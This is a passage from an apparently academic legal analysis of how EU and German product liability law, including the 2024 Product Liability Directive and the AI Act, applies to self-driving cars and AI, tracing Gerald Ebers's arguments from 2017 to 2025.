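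The European Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic* (2002), decided the same day. Greece had left out the Directive's €500 threshold and argued that member states were free to protect consumers better. The court rejected that argument and held that the Directive fully harmonises the matters it regulates. Germany therefore could not have removed the threshold from its own Act, although Pütz and colleagues suggested it might. It could have raised the €85 million limit, because the Directive leaves member states a choice there. A general presumption of defect in the Product Liability Act would have been hard to reconcile with Article 4 of the Directive, which requires the victim to prove the defect.

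The European Court of Justice explained in the Greek case that the Directive does not exclude liability on other grounds, "such as fault or a warranty in respect of latent defects". Germany could therefore keep producer liability in tort under section 823. Its courts had already made fault easier to prove in the fowl pest case, but victims still had to prove the defect. Ebers considered this the main difficulty for victims.

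The legislature might have gone further and presumed that a carmaker had breached its duty whenever its car crashed in self-driving mode. It is uncertain whether EU law would have allowed this. Ebers argued that a design defect is largely the same as a breach of duty. If so, such a rule would look very much like a claim under the Directive with the burden of proof reversed.

The Court of Justice dealt with a related problem on 26 March 2026 in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur* (C-338/24). A French claimant who had become ill after a vaccination was too late to sue under the Directive, and wanted to rely on the manufacturer's failure to monitor the product and warn of its risks. Tulibacka (2025), in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, had argued that this should not be allowed because a court cannot find such a failure without also assessing whether the product was safe.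 According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the Court allowed fault-based claims because the faulty conduct is different from the defect. The barrister Dilworth (2026), in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*, calls the judgment "unsurprising".

The judgment makes it safer to rely on German producer liability, especially where a carmaker learned of a danger after the sale and did nothing. It gives less support to a presumption based on the crash alone, because the claimant could then win without any evidence of what the manufacturer did wrong.

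Germany also could not have created a special defect-based regime for carmakers, because the Directive preserves only special systems that already existed when member states were notified of it. The strict liability for manufacturers that Ebers supported in 2017 might have been possible, since it would depend on the vehicle's danger rather than on a defect. The Court gave fault and warranties only as examples of other grounds for liability, and it did not say whether danger could be one. Ebers was therefore right that Germany could not simply rewrite the Product Liability Act, but Germany may have had more freedom outside that Act than his argument suggests.

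## How the argument returns in Ebers's work on EU liability for AI

The problems Ebers described for cars also arise with other products that run on AI. In a 2021 article, he asked whether EU consumer law could address them. A trader may use AI with customers, for example to set personalised prices, or may sell a product that contains it, such as a self-driving car. Ebers found that EU law had no satisfactory answers to most of the resulting questions.

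Two of the gaps resemble those in his work on cars. A consumer who buys a faulty digital product has a right to repair or a lower price even if the trader did nothing wrong, but EU law leaves damages to the member states, which may require fault. Ebers doubted that, where fault is required, a trader would be liable for an AI error nobody could have foreseen or avoided. The buyer may also be unable to show that the product was faulty when it was bought if its software is opaque and keeps changing.

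Ebers returned to product liability in a chapter on follow-on actions in Ebers, Gsell and colleagues' conference volume *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025). By then the EU had adopted the 2024 Directive, which he expected to make compensation for defective AI systems much easier to obtain. He was considerably more optimistic than in his 2021 lecture, mostly because of the new rules.

### Software, suppliers and updates

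Software is a product under Article 4 of the 2024 Directive, whether the car stores it or accesses it through a network. Lennart Lutz, a lawyer at Volkswagen's software company Cariad, wrote the volume's chapter on the car industry in a personal capacity. Lutz thinks most German authors already read the old law this way, but the new wording ends the dispute. A company that writes driving software now clearly counts as a manufacturer, so the keeper's insurer can sue both it and the carmaker.

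Article 4 also covers digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If the carmaker builds such a service into the car and wrong data leads to an accident, it cannot object that the error lay in a service rather than a product. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable. The insurer may still not know which company made the mistake, but it has more defendants to choose from and takes less risk in suing the carmaker.

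Article 7 requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. Ebers points to a recital in the Directive's explanatory preamble under which manufacturers are liable for harm from unexpected behaviour that a product develops. The defence he had feared in 2017, that an algorithm's capacity to change is never a defect, is now unlikely to succeed.

The date the product reached the market is also no longer decisive. Under Article 7, a court can consider the whole period that the manufacturer keeps control of the product, which may be many years for a car that receives updates over the internet. Under Article 11, the manufacturer cannot rely on the car's safe condition at sale if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. In practice, this comes close to the duty to update that Wagner wanted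 to introduce in tort.

The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect is still available, but it too now depends on what could be discovered during the period of control. A carmaker that could not have known about a weakness in 2027 may be unable to use the defence in 2029 if research has revealed the weakness by then and the company still controls the software.

The new law also removes some of the financial limits on recourse, including the €500 threshold for property damage. Helmut Heiss, who wrote the volume's chapter on insurance, notes that member states may no longer cap a manufacturer's liability. Germany's €85 million limit therefore cannot apply to claims under the new law. The Directive still excludes property that its owner uses only for business.

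### Disclosure and presumptions

The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but Article 9 now lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. An insurer could ask for test results, training records or fleet statistics, most of which only the manufacturer has.

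Under Article 10(2), the court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the claimant proves that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- the claimant proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Under Article 10(4), if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

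Insurers can also use these rules, because Article 5 lets a person who has taken over the victim's claim, by law or by contract, sue under the Directive. Lutz likewise includes recourse by insurers among the product liability claims that may follow an accident.

Suppose the new rules raise the insurer's chance of success in the cyclist's case from 20 to 60 per cent. With the same loss of €60,000 and the same expert's bill of €15,000, its expected gain is

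0.60 × €60,000 − €15,000 = €36,000 − €15,000 = €21,000.

The insurer would now sue, whereas before it expected to lose €3,000 by doing so. The 60 per cent is an assumption, and there are no court decisions yet from which to estimate the real figure. Smaller claims would still be a problem. A 60 per cent chance of recovering €20,000 is worth €12,000, which does not cover the expert's bill. Disclosure may not reduce that bill, because someone has to analyse what the manufacturer hands over.

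Lutz expects some of the new rules to change little. He argues that if courts apply Article 9 with restraint, it hardly goes beyond the orders to produce documents that German civil procedure already allows. He also doubts that the presumption for obvious malfunctions will apply to many new cases. The Directive's example is a glass bottle that bursts in normal use, and German courts had already eased the burden of proof for bottles.

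A self-driving car that hits a clearly visible cyclist might count as an obvious malfunction too. If courts accept this, the manufacturer will have to show that the car was not defective, much as under the presumption that Pütz and colleagues proposed in 2018. Manufacturers could answer with Wagner's point that a safer fleet will still have some absurd-looking crashes.

Lutz is much more worried about Article 10(4). He argues that disclosure already makes up for the claimant's lack of information, that manufacturers often cannot reconstruct an accident either, and that the user of the product may know more about what happened. He also objects that a judge would have to be convinced only of a suspicion, and no longer of an actual defect.

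The objection about disclosure is weak, because the presumption applies only where disclosure has not been enough. The objection about the user is somewhat persuasive for a Level 3 driver, but not for a cyclist or an insurer. His last objection is the most serious, since a manufacturer could be held liable for a car that was not defective merely because nobody can explain the accident. EU legislators accepted that risk in the Directive to reduce the risk that victims of defective products receive nothing.

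None of the presumptions defines a defect. Lutz notes that German courts have not yet decided which standard of comparison applies to automated cars. The insurer therefore still has to argue for a standard to show that a defect is likely. Its chances may be good if the court compares the car with a careful human driver, but poor if it considers the accident record of the whole fleet.

The Directive narrows the choice a little. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one is already on the market or appears later. The old law mentioned only later products. Lutz welcomes the change because carmakers sell vehicles in very different price classes. The change also makes it hard to argue that every self-driving car except the safest is defective.

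### Whether a breach of the AI Act can support a claim

Most of Ebers's 2025 chapter addresses a new question, whether an injured person can use the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, to win damages. He takes his model from competition law. Once the European Commission has found that companies formed a cartel, a customer who sues one of those companies for damages over the same conduct does not have to prove the cartel again, because the national court cannot contradict the Commission's finding.

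The equivalent for AI would be a finding by a market surveillance authority, which can order companies to correct or recall a system that breaks the AI Act. Ebers first concludes that the law does not yet recognise follow-on actions of this kind. The AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation unchanged. The 2024 Directive mentions the AI Act repeatedly in its recitals but not in its binding articles, and neither text obliges a civil court to accept the authority's finding.

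His final answer is more favourable to claimants, because the breach can help them even if the authority's decision is not binding. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. An AI system that breaches a mandatory safety rule is therefore defective if the rule protects an interest that the Directive also protects, such as health. Proof of the breach also triggers the presumption in Article 10(2). This overlap is awkward, since a rebuttable presumption adds little if the breach already amounts to a defect.

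Ebers then identifies which parts of the AI Act a claimant could use. These include the rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, because they are at least partly meant to prevent injuries. They also include the duty to build in automatic logging, which helps companies notice dangers in time. A claimant could not rely on a missing CE mark or incomplete technical documentation, because neither makes the system dangerous. Nor could a claimant rely on rules about how people may use AI, because they do not concern the safety of the product itself.

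The claimant must fully prove the breach, which may be difficult because the AI Act describes its requirements only in general terms. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to specify them in detail. Compliance with their standards is voluntary, so Ebers doubts that breaching one triggers the presumption in Article 10. He would instead treat the breach as prima facie evidence, which lets a court infer a defect unless the manufacturer casts doubt on the inference. As under the old law, a manufacturer that complied with every standard could still be liable.

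He would also accept a recall under the AI Act as prima facie evidence of a defect. The evidence would be weaker if the authority had overlooked something or the manufacturer had acted on a mere suspicion. This partly answers Lutz, who fears that courts will punish careful manufacturers for voluntary recalls. A recital says that recalls alone create no presumption of a defect, and Lutz finds it unclear what role they then play.

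Ebers calls the result an "unechte" (not quite genuine) follow-on action. Claimants can use what the authority has discovered, but the civil court has to make its own assessment. He welcomes this link between safety law and liability because it should prevent contradictory decisions and save the courts work, but he is unsure whether courts will use it.

Many typical AI harms fall outside the Directive because it does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, whatever rule the system broke. Ebers mentions a search engine that falsely accused a professor of terrorism, and automated trading that cost investors 20 million dollars. These exclusions matter less for self-driving cars, because the harm they cause is mostly injury and property damage.

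### Why cars are a special case

The AI Act limits this argument for cars. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act does not apply to high-risk AI in products already covered by certain older safety laws, including the EU's type-approval rules for motor vehicles. The requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight therefore do not bind the makers of driving software directly. The Commission only has to take them into account when it adopts further rules under the type-approval laws, so the cyclist's insurer could not simply point to a breach of the AI Act.

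It could still point to a breach of vehicle law, because Article 10 of the Directive covers any mandatory safety requirement. Lutz explains that the EU's type-approval regulation relies mainly on United Nations rules, which set detailed requirements for almost every system in a car. Regulation 79 covers steering, for example, and Regulation 157 covers automated driving on motorways. A breach of such a rule should be easier to prove than a breach of the AI Act's general provisions.

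These rules also affect missing data, one of the obstacles Ebers listed in 2021. EU law already requires an event data recorder in cars, and Regulation 157 requires a separate data store for automated driving. According to a recital that Ebers cites, the presumption of a defect applies in particular to a product that lacks a recording device required by law, so missing data would help the insurer in that case. Lutz advises manufacturers that records of a vehicle's operation, together with careful documentation of development and tests, may in some cases be their only protection against the new presumptions.

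But most cars on the road will have passed type approval, and an insurer will rarely find that a car broke a specific technical rule. If the driving software complied with every rule and still made a mistake, the insurer has to rely on Article 10(4). The AI Act argument, the most original part of Ebers's chapter, is therefore less useful for self-driving cars than the general rules on evidence.

### Which claims the new law covers

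Germany is implementing the Directive just in time. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung 2026), had its first reading on 4 March 2026. In *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Hausding (2026) announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the Bundestag adopted the act that month and that its rules apply from 9 December, and calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

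According to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the bill covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The old Act continues to apply to cars already sold. Two identical cars can therefore fall under different laws because one reached the market in November and the other in January. German courts will probably have to apply both laws until at least the end of 2036, because the old Act has a ten-year limit on claims.

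An update could bring an older car under the 2024 Directive. Under one of the Directive's recitals, a product that is substantially modified by an update counts as newly placed on the market when the update is made. Courts will have to decide how large a change is substantial. A small correction to the braking software would probably not be enough, but an update that gives a car a new self-driving function might be.

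The EU has not changed producer liability in tort. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to adapt national tort law to AI, but later withdrew it. An insurer seeking to recover the cost of a damaged bus, for instance, still has to rely on section 823 of the German Civil Code and the rules on proof that German courts have developed.

### Continuity and influence

The 2025 chapter cites the 2017 one twice, once for the parallel between a defect and a breach of duty, and once (to page 104) for the view that a breach of a technical standard is prima facie evidence of a defect. Ebers now applies the same reasoning to harmonised standards under the AI Act and to official recalls, so part of the follow-on argument goes back to his work on cars. In the 2025 conclusions, he welcomes the closer link between safety law and liability but does not repeat his 2017 support for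 strict liability for manufacturers.

It is much harder to show that his early work influenced the Directive. Ebers himself traces the reform to a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics and to proposals a Commission expert group presented in November 2019. The group wanted strict liability for operators of especially dangerous AI systems, such as robots in public spaces, and compulsory insurance where AI exposed others to increased risk. It also recommended making manufacturers liable for defective updates and making defects easier to prove. The Directive adopted the ideas on updates and proof but not strict liability for operators.

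By the time the Commission presented its proposals in 2022, Wagner, Borghetti, and Pütz and colleagues had also published criticisms of the old law, several of them close to Ebers's own. The Directive's resemblance to what he had asked for is therefore weak evidence that he influenced it, since the reform could easily have looked the same even if no one involved had read his 2017 chapter.
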